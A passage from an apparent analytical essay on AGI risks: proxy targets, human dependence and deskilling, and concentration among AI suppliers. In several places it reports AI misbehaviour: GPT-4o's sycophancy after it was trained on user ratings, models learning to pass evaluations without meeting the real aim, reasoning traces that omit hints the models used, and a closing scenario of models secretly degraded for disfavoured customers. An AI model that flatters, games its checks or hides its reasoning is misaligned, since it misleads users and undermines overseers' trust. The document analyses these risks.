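Together, the two studies suggest that ranking by engagement increases hostility a little. The effect of the ranking itself is probably smaller than two points, because the extension targeted hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed still contains many of them. An earlier experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no such effect. The researchers studied more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 election and gave some of them chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes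 did not change detectably.

Hostility is also only one part of wellbeing. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections reported an increase in wellbeing of about 0.09 standard deviations. This small improvement reflects everything about Facebook, including the time it takes up, not just the way it ranks posts. The evidence that engagement is a flawed proxy for wellbeing is much stronger than the evidence that pursuing it has done great damage.

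### Approval and famous problems as targets

Chatbots provide a clearer case of a developer over-optimising a proxy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

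The withdrawal is also evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the argument, because the company noticed the problem and acted within days. It could do so partly because the flattery was absurd enough for users to share examples online. Milder flattery is harder to notice. It was present in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, whose social effects the previous section described.

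Famous problems in mathematics may be turning into a similar target. Solving them is a proxy for understanding, and for most of the subject's history the two went together, because a person who solved one usually had to find new ideas and explain them to colleagues. AI can now solve some of these problems, and a computer can certify an AI's proof even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. This resembles a breakdown at extremes, since the proxy worked over the range that human mathematicians could reach.

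Mathematicians can still study a proof found by an AI, and the model may be able to help explain it. Any harm would come mainly from people neglecting the slower work of understanding proofs because it earns less attention and money.

### What AGI would add to existing targets

Human institutions have long optimised proxies. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the effects of the British government's four-hour target for patients in English emergency departments. Reported waiting times improved greatly, but some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they could meet the target. The target probably did more good than harm, as targets often do, because hospital managers had limited time to look for ways around it and many doctors and nurses cared about the patients.

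AGI could weaken both of these limits. It could search far more thoroughly than any manager for ways to improve a figure, and it could replace the nurse who ignores the target because a patient looks ill. Neth adds that a flawed proxy matters much more in an AI system that operates worldwide than in one person's decisions. Hospitals make different mistakes and can learn from one another, but if they all used the same system, they might all make the same mistake.

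GDP is the most important proxy for wellbeing that AGI might make unreliable. It has been a good guide even though it leaves out unpaid care and leisure and counts the cost of cleaning up pollution as production. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and found that it was highly correlated with GDP per person across countries, although individual countries often departed from the pattern. Part of the reason is that producers have needed healthy, educated workers and have paid them wages they could spend on themselves. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI, output keeps growing fast after wages have collapsed, so a government that judged its success by GDP would see record figures.

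Governments, however, do not pursue GDP above all else. They often reject policies that economists expect to increase it, such as allowing more immigration or more building, because voters care about other things. Voters who had lost their wages would presumably complain loudly even if GDP were growing. The danger is greatest where the people harmed cannot make their complaints heard, or where the harm is too gradual for them to connect it with the target.

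A general system might also need proxies less than today's software. A feed algorithm can only count clicks, but a hospital could tell an AGI to improve patients' health and not to manipulate the waiting-time figures. The system would understand this at least as well as a human manager, but it could understand the instruction without having learned to follow it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models trained on imperfect rewards learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real aim. If trainers can only reward what they can check, a more intelligent system may become better at passing the checks. Perhaps the main uncertainty in the whole argument is how well good behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot.

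### Measuring wellbeing better, or asking people

AI could measure many things that institutions now ignore. A hospital that records only how long patients waited could have an AI interview each of them a month later about their pain and whether they could work. The AI could conduct and summarise thousands of these interviews, which would be far too expensive with human interviewers.

Asking people what they want already improves some proxies. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. It contained less anger and hostility towards the other side than the engagement feed. But it could also show people more views they already agreed with, because users tended to reject tweets from their opponents. Ranking by stated wishes satisfied users more than ranking by clicks, but it may serve democracy less well.

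People's reports of their own wellbeing are proxies too. Christiano lists improving someone's reported life satisfaction as an easy goal, in contrast with helping that person live a good life. An AI rewarded for high reported satisfaction could improve people's lives, but it could also lower their expectations, flatter them before the interview or persuade them that eight out of ten is a normal answer. As AI becomes better at persuasion, people's opinions become a less safe target for it. Keeping the interviewers independent of the system they assess would help, as would using the answers to decide whether to continue a policy instead of to reward the AI directly.

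Even perfect measurement would not settle what to measure. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of wellbeing. On the first, a good life contains more pleasure than suffering. On the second, it is one in which people get what they want. On the third, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Someone who spends every evening happily talking to a companion chatbot may do well on the first two accounts and badly on the third. Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman disagreed about artificial companions along similar lines.

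An AGI optimising wellbeing would also need a rule for combining the wellbeing of different people. Suppose a policy raises the life satisfaction of 90% of the population from 7 to 9 and lowers that of the other 10% from 7 to 3. The average rises to 8.4, yet many people would oppose the policy because of what it does to the minority. An AGI could calculate the consequences more accurately than any government, but no measurement could settle this disagreement. If one company's or one country's answer became the target for systems used worldwide, everyone else would be subject to it. Letting communities choose and revise their own targets would reduce that risk, although some would choose targets that harm their own minorities.

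### Targets that work as their owners intend

If engagement brings in advertising revenue, it is quite a good proxy for what shareholders want, and any harm that engagement-based feeds do to users comes from a conflict between their interests and those of shareholders. People often describe these feeds as a mistake, as if the company had wanted to make its users happy and chosen the wrong measure, and this may be partly true.

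The arithmetic of the earlier example is the same whether *a* and *b* matter to one person or to different people. If the same person values both, moving everything into *a* is an error that person will want to correct. If *a* is the income of a company's owners and *b* is the wellbeing of its customers, the owners may be pleased with *a* = 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a robot that fails the person who gave it the target, so their theorem concerns the case of one person. Their remedy, in which people watch the results and revise the target, relies on those who can revise it also suffering from its faults.

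One can often tell the two apart by asking whether the owner would change the target after learning all its effects. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model when the effects became public, so the target was apparently bad for the company as well as for its users. By contrast, a company that tests its models on famous mathematical problems may have good commercial reasons to carry on even if it believes that mathematical understanding is suffering, because these problems bring publicity and show investors what a model can do.

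Better measurement helps when a target is badly specified. If a target serves its owner well but harms other people, better measurement may make things worse, because a company that knows exactly how much its customers will tolerate can take more from them. The people harmed need a way to penalise the owner, such as suing, voting for regulation or moving to a competitor.

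## Relying on systems that people cannot check

To rely on something is to use it and expect it to work. Reliance becomes dependence when stopping would be hard because people have lost the skills, the alternatives or the means of checking they would need. A translator who uses software for her first drafts relies on it, and she becomes dependent once she can no longer translate well alone or her clients have stopped paying for the time that takes.

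People already depend on many things they do not understand, and are mostly better off for it. Anyone who argues that AGI would create harmful dependence therefore has to show that depending on AI would be worse than depending on, say, the water supply.

### Four familiar cases

Every rich country depends on electricity. No city has kept the gas lamps and carthorses it would need to go back, and a week-long blackout would kill people. But a power cut is obvious as soon as it happens, thousands of engineers understand the grid, and a hospital can keep a diesel generator in the basement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, electricity gives people far more control over their lives, as long as the supply continues.

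Most patients cannot tell whether a doctor's diagnosis is good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) think this gives doctors the potential to disempower their patients, and point out that medicine responds with ethical training and a principle of respect for patients' choices. A patient can also ask a second doctor to examine the evidence separately, because other doctors still have the skill to check a diagnosis.

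Calculators have replaced a skill without causing much dependence. Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that pupils' mathematical skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 and sees 24,960 can notice that the answer should be near 2,500, but this requires some feel for numbers, which people usually get by learning arithmetic first.

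Relying on satellite navigation probably weakens spatial memory. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, but in that group heavier use was associated with a steeper decline. Most drivers can tolerate this loss because they soon find out if the system has taken them to the wrong place.

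Sharma and colleagues say that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act according to their own values. They may underestimate the risk of depending on GPS. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 after many years without it, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals.

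### What would make AI different

Relying on a system seems fairly safe when its users notice failures, experts understand it, and somebody keeps the skills needed to check or replace it. AGI might weaken all three protections at once. A shopkeeper who asks an AGI whether a lease is fair cannot judge the answer, and the engineers who built the AGI cannot fully explain how it reached that answer. If lawyers let AI draft and review leases for 20 years, fewer of them will be able to spot a bad clause.

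Each of these problems has precedents. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they make people unconscious, which is acceptable largely because anyone can see whether the patients wake up. Some AI output is also easy to check. Mathematicians can accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude without trusting Claude, because Lean checks every step and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in November 2026. There is no comparable check for advice on whether to close a factory or how to bring up a child, because the results may take years to appear and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

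Checking may also become harder as AI improves. A lawyer who reviews 250 leases a year would stay alert if an AI made a serious mistake in one out of every ten. If it made one in every 500, she would encounter a mistake about once every two years, so she would have good reason to read quickly and little practice at recognising one.

### What experts can see inside a model

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which other programmers can read. Developers instead make a language model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until its output is close to what they want. People call the model opaque because developers can look up any of these numbers but have no labels for what each one does, and one number may contribute to many unrelated abilities.

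Researchers can trace some of the calculations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which it had not used. The tracing captured only a fraction of the model's calculation, even for short prompts, and a person needed several hours to make sense of the result.

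Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would mention using hints placed in test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Written reasoning can therefore expose a problem, but a model can also have problems that its reasoning doesn't mention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

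Human experts are opaque too. A doctor cannot inspect her own neurons, and people often give tidy explanations for decisions they made on instinct. But people have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and doctors who trained in different places will often make different mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so asking a second copy is a much weaker check than asking a second doctor.

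### Losing a skill after AI takes over part of the work

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and looked only at examinations doctors carried out without it.

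The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 such examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist.

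The study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have found less. The patients may also have differed. The result justifies better studies, but it is only weak evidence that AI causes experienced doctors to lose their skill.

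Even if AI did cause the whole drop, hospitals might be right to use it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection rates with AI, mainly because doctors find more very small growths. It is still unclear whether this prevents deaths. If AI raised detection by 6 percentage points when it was on and lowered it by 6 when it was off, a hospital that used it in more than half of its examinations would find more adenomas overall. The harm depends on how often doctors have to work without AI and how often they need their own skill to catch what it misses.

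### Never learning the skill

Someone who starts with AI may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025). The students practised mathematics in four sessions and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

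| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, and they did not realise they had learned less. Students given hints avoided this loss, but their large gains in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. The exams came straight after the practice sessions, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would have lasted.

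*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among adults. In a randomised trial, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts did much better than those who let it write everything, though they may already have been keener to learn.

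Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 produced conflicting results:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress there, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). Stronger students gained the most.
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, found that the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
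- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials differ in the students' age, the subject, the software and what it was compared with, so any of these could explain the disagreement. Supervision is another plausible explanation, since teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone. Google was also reporting on its own product. Together, the trials show that AI does not consistently help or harm learning.

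Developers can influence which of these happens. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on behaviours that support people's ability to shape their own future. In one set of tests, a simulated student asked for help with a problem but did not want to be told the answer. Some models asked helpful questions, while others gave the answer away. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall, and it did not consistently improve as models became more capable. The researchers used AI to simulate the students and mark the replies, so the scores do not measure what real students learned.

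### Handing over personal decisions

People also use AI to decide how to treat a partner or whether to leave a job. Sharma and colleagues carried out the largest study of this. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A chat rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Examples include an AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot or writing every message a user sends to a girlfriend.

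Researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. At the first rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. With moderate cases of any kind included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% in those about software.

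Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that apparently went against their values. Some had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study also rated how much people seemed to need the AI. The severe end included users who said they could not get through the day without it, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. AI may have displaced those sources, but it is just as possible that these people turned to AI because they had nobody else.

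These rates are rough. Over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone became more dependent over months, and many people who regret taking advice will never tell the chatbot. The data come from one company's users, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. The researchers also did not try to measure lost skill. If a man can no longer write a difficult letter himself but his AI always says what he means, he is dependent on it, but the study's definition does not count him as disempowered.

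Disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of chats that users had rated. This does not show that the models got worse, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users rated these chats more favourably than average, except when they showed signs of regret. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, as it encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

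People also rely on AI for companionship. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This doesn't show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to look for an artificial friend. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so few of them can have relied on AI alone.

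### From individuals to a whole society

A society can keep a skill even if most of its members lose it. Very few people can repair a power station, for example, but those few are enough. Dependence on AI would endanger a whole country only if specialists also lost their skills or the training of new specialists broke down.

Carvalho describes how this might happen in a scenario in which human productivity collapses. AGI would then arrive sooner than expected, because people had become worse at their jobs as well as because machines had become better. He proposes four feedback loops:

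- People invest less in learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in programming contests to beating 85% of them. A teenager who reads this may decide not to learn to program, which makes it easier for the next version to beat that generation.
- Skills support one another. Economists who have never struggled through a proof may find it harder to think of new theories, so automating the routine work could damage the creative work.
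- People learn from those around them. If some teenagers stop studying, their classmates may learn less too.
- Unemployment removes role models. Children who grow up among adults without jobs may be less likely to acquire habits such as punctuality and persistence.

Carvalho compares this with the decline of literacy after the fall of the Western Roman Empire, and with the damage that colonialism did to indigenous societies. Both cases show that a population can lose abilities it once had. But war, dispossession and the removal of children from their families did much of that damage, and AI need not cause any of these.

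Feedback leads to a collapse only if each round does about as much damage as the last. Suppose AI makes people 10 points less productive on some scale, employers respond by automating more, and each further round causes half as much loss as the one before. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on would then total only 20 points. Carvalho does not estimate whether later rounds would do about as much damage as earlier ones.

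Employers may fail to notice that they are losing expertise. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output persuades managers that they no longer need the people who used to do the work, so they hire fewer beginners. The harm appears years later, when something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system. Rohde has not measured this effect, but the argument fits the payroll data, in which employment of young people fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. Rohde also cites a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they had become faster. Better tools have probably made the 19% figure obsolete. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant here, because an organisation will struggle to work out what it would lose without AI if it cannot tell how much AI is helping.

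### Cognitive debt

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models similar concerns mathematically. Each person has a stock of cognitive capital, *k*, the ability to reason and check things unaided. Each also has a cognitive debt, *b*, the stock of work they have produced with AI but could not reproduce, check or correct alone. In every period, people choose what fraction of their thinking to hand to AI, *a*, and how much deliberate practice to do, *x*.

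In normal times, a person's output is *k* multiplied by a factor that increases with *a* and with the quality of the AI. Capital shrinks by a fixed proportion each period, and people rebuild it by thinking for themselves and practising. Debt grows with interest and with the use of AI, and only practice reduces it. When the AI fails or is given a problem beyond its abilities, output falls because the AI helps less and because the debt now reduces it.

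An example with made-up numbers shows why people might accept this. Suppose someone starts with capital of *k* = 100, loses 10% of it each year, and regains 10 units by doing all the thinking alone. Capital and output both stay at 100. If the person hands half the thinking to AI and regains only 5 units a year, capital slowly falls to 50. But if AI triples the person's output, output is still 150. The loss becomes visible only when the AI is no help and output drops to 50, minus the amount lost to the debt.

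The model's main result is that the risk of a crisis grows during quiet periods while people think it is shrinking. People estimate the risk of failure from how often they have seen one. Someone who believes the annual risk is 10%, and lowers that estimate by a fifth after each year without trouble, will put it at 3.3% after five years. People therefore hand over more of their thinking, which raises the ratio of debt to capital across society. In the model, that ratio determines the true probability of a crisis. Meng compares this with the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that long calm periods encourage risky borrowing. When a crisis comes, people under pressure to keep up their output may respond by using even more AI.

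The model shows that these assumptions are consistent with each other, but it does not test them. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than capital wears out and that a higher ratio of debt to capital makes crises more likely, so much of the instability is built in from the start. AI in the model also gets worse as people use it more, whereas real AI systems have improved quickly while their use has grown. And people in the model do not learn by reasoning about how the risk works. Airlines know that pilots rarely see an emergency, so they have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators instead of waiting to learn from a crash.

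### Whether shared knowledge would run down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine a loss that could occur even if every individual uses AI sensibly. They separate general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and each makes the other more useful. The argument has four steps:

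1. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about that patient, and also adds a little to what all doctors know.
2. The doctor gets most of the benefit of the first kind of learning but almost none of the second, so doctors already put in less effort than would be best for everyone.
3. AI that gives accurate advice about each patient reduces the reason to make the effort.
4. Less effort means less new general knowledge. This makes effort even less rewarding, because general knowledge is what makes the details of a case meaningful.

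In the model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough. Society may then be best off with moderately accurate AI, because beyond some point the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

Collapse requires people to cut their effort sharply as AI becomes more accurate. If AI becomes 10% more accurate and people respond with 1% less effort, the elasticity is 0.1, and if they respond with 20% less, it is 2. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper does not estimate this elasticity, and that professional standards and curiosity may keep it low in some fields. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Older experts who learned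 without AI could keep teaching younger ones, although this would help only as long as the young had some reason to learn.

The best evidence of such a decline comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi consider this consistent with the theory, but note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. Some of the missing questions may also have been answered many times before.

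AGI changes the argument because the main results of Acemoglu and colleagues hold only if AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort. They also find that general knowledge does not vanish completely if AI can produce some of it without people, and an AI that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis can clearly add to general knowledge. With AGI, the world's stock of knowledge might grow quickly while the part that people understand shrinks. People would then depend on machines to use that knowledge, and on whoever could withdraw access to those machines.

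### Whether people would learn something else instead

The usual reply is that tools free people to learn other things. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. People who write things down probably memorise less, but writing has also let people build on the work of others who died centuries ago.

People can even become better at what the machine does. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after an AI beat the world's best players, and people began trying more original moves. However, Go players had a strong reason to keep learning because tournaments ban AI, while most employers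 have no such rule.

It is also unclear what people should learn instead. After earlier waves of automation, workers moved from physical tasks to mental ones, and Carvalho fears that AGI may leave people no higher-level work to move into. Schools could make this worse. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a school that uses AI wherever it speeds up teaching, and therefore spends more time on skills that AI will soon make less valuable, such as routine programming. In a survey, the skills that teachers thought AI could best help to teach also tended to be more exposed to automation, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But the survey covered only 20 teachers, and the exposure ratings came from an AI model.

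Existing studies cannot settle the matter because most last minutes or weeks and test only the skill that AI took over. A better trial would assign some people to use AI and others to work without it for several years, regularly test both groups without AI, and record what the users did with the time they saved. Kallel and El Louadi think the theory of knowledge collapse would fail outright if people systematically put the effort AI saves them into work that adds to public knowledge. Researchers could also plant errors in AI output and see whether experienced users become better or worse at finding them.

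Whether people can safely give up skills to AGI may depend as much on the tools available to check its work as on the people themselves. If independent tools could check medical or legal advice as reliably as the software Lean checks a mathematical proof, people could safely let many skills go, as they did with long division. But if only another copy of the same AI could check its advice, some people would have to keep practising medicine and law without it, even when it was better at both.

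## Dependence on a few suppliers of AI

People who depend on AI also depend on the companies that supply it, and on the governments that can give those companies orders. A hospital with enough skilled doctors to check everything its AI recommends could still be in trouble if the supplier withdrew the model overnight.

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a country can turn one-sided dependence into power. As Akimitsu (2026) summarises the idea in *Artificial Intelligence*, a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Hirschman had Nazi Germany in mind. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. If the trade had stopped, most Germans would barely have noticed, while Bulgaria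 would have had to find new buyers for more than half of its exports. Germany could therefore win political favours without open threats.

An AI supplier's power over a customer comes from the difference between what each would lose if the supplier cut the customer off. Suppose a bank pays $5 million a year to an AI company with revenue of $50 billion. If the company cut the bank off, it would lose 0.01% of its revenue, while the bank might lose $200 million because its fraud checks and customer service stopped working. The bank would accept unpleasant terms to avoid that. But if another supplier could take over within a week at a cost of $2 million, the first company could extract little more than $2 million.

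Companies and governments would probably use this power differently. A company mostly wants its customers' money, so it is more likely to raise prices than to cut anyone off. A government may want a trade concession or a military base, and it can order companies on its territory to stop serving a country. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the chokepoint effect. They also describe a panopticon effect, in which a state watches the traffic through a network it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that frontier AI now fits the same pattern. Suppliers may store prompts, which can reveal a good deal about a customer's plans. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable model so that it can investigate misuse.

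### Why the most capable models come from few companies

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration because the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows (economies of scale) and one product can serve many markets (economies of scope). A general model can write software, translate contracts and answer complaints, so its developer can spread the cost of training across industries that used to have separate suppliers.

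Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training a model, and then $20 a year on computing for each customer. The larger company has 100 million customers and the smaller has 10 million, so their total costs per customer are $30 and $120. If both charge $40, the larger makes a profit of $1 billion, enough to train another model, while the smaller loses $800 million.

The cost of training the most advanced models has also risen quickly, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a model today would need between $8 billion and $43 billion for its successor three years later. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the resulting loop, in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

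Other inputs can strengthen the loop. Chips are scarce, and large companies can reserve them years in advance. Customers' conversations help a developer find its model's weaknesses. Few people have experience training very large models, and they often want to work where the computing power is. Marciniak adds that customers who have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products find it costly to leave.

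None of these advantages is completely secure. Experts change employers and take what they know with them. Rivals can use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Companies that lack revenue can raise money from investors. The company that built Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, was founded in 2023 as xAI. That suggests newcomers can enter the market, though perhaps only with the backing of one of the richest people in the world.

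AI developers' reliance on investors also puts their customers at risk. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers borrow and raise far more than they earn, so some could close if investors lost confidence. They think another company would probably buy a failed developer, but customers might then face different prices and slower improvements.

### Concentration further up the supply chain

Akimitsu measures each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market would score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that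 would produce the same score.

| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 |

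Most public debate about AI monopolies therefore concerns companies in the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Competition authorities can do little about the other parts, because the dominant suppliers there are often foreign companies or controlled by foreign states.

Akimitsu argues that the main danger upstream is losing access to an input rather than paying more for it. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a device, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9% to the device's cost, but a manufacturer with no gallium may be unable to make the device. Geology is not the main obstacle to finding other suppliers, since gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores and, where figures for mineral reserves exist, the reserves are less geographically concentrated than refining. Other countries could build refineries, though that would take time.

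The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it gives shares by company for models but by country for minerals. A country's share is at least as large as that of any company in it. If one government can give orders to most of the leading AI developers, a foreign buyer has fewer independent suppliers than the score of 1,150 suggests.

Figures on computing power support this. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Center for New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index* (April 2026), report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used data also published by Epoch AI, gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. Those two shares alone score 5,850 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration, compared with 5,000 for an even split between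 two countries. The paper's data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the split between the United States and China is uncertain.

China's position may be weaker than its second place implies. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, since China could have many more data centres of moderate size.

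### Companies that merge with the security state

Carvalho's first mechanism begins with this kind of concentration and ends with AI companies and governments sharing control of much of the world economy:

1. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy.
2. The state helps finance the leading companies, limits competition among them, and protects their models from theft. Because the models could help design weapons, intelligence agencies and the armed forces become closely involved. Carvalho calls the result "the AI complex".
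3. With government backing, these companies can borrow cheaply and buy their suppliers and customers. They can also raise prices for businesses that have reorganised around AI.
4. Businesses and countries that displease the complex lose access to the best models, or get models that secretly work less well.

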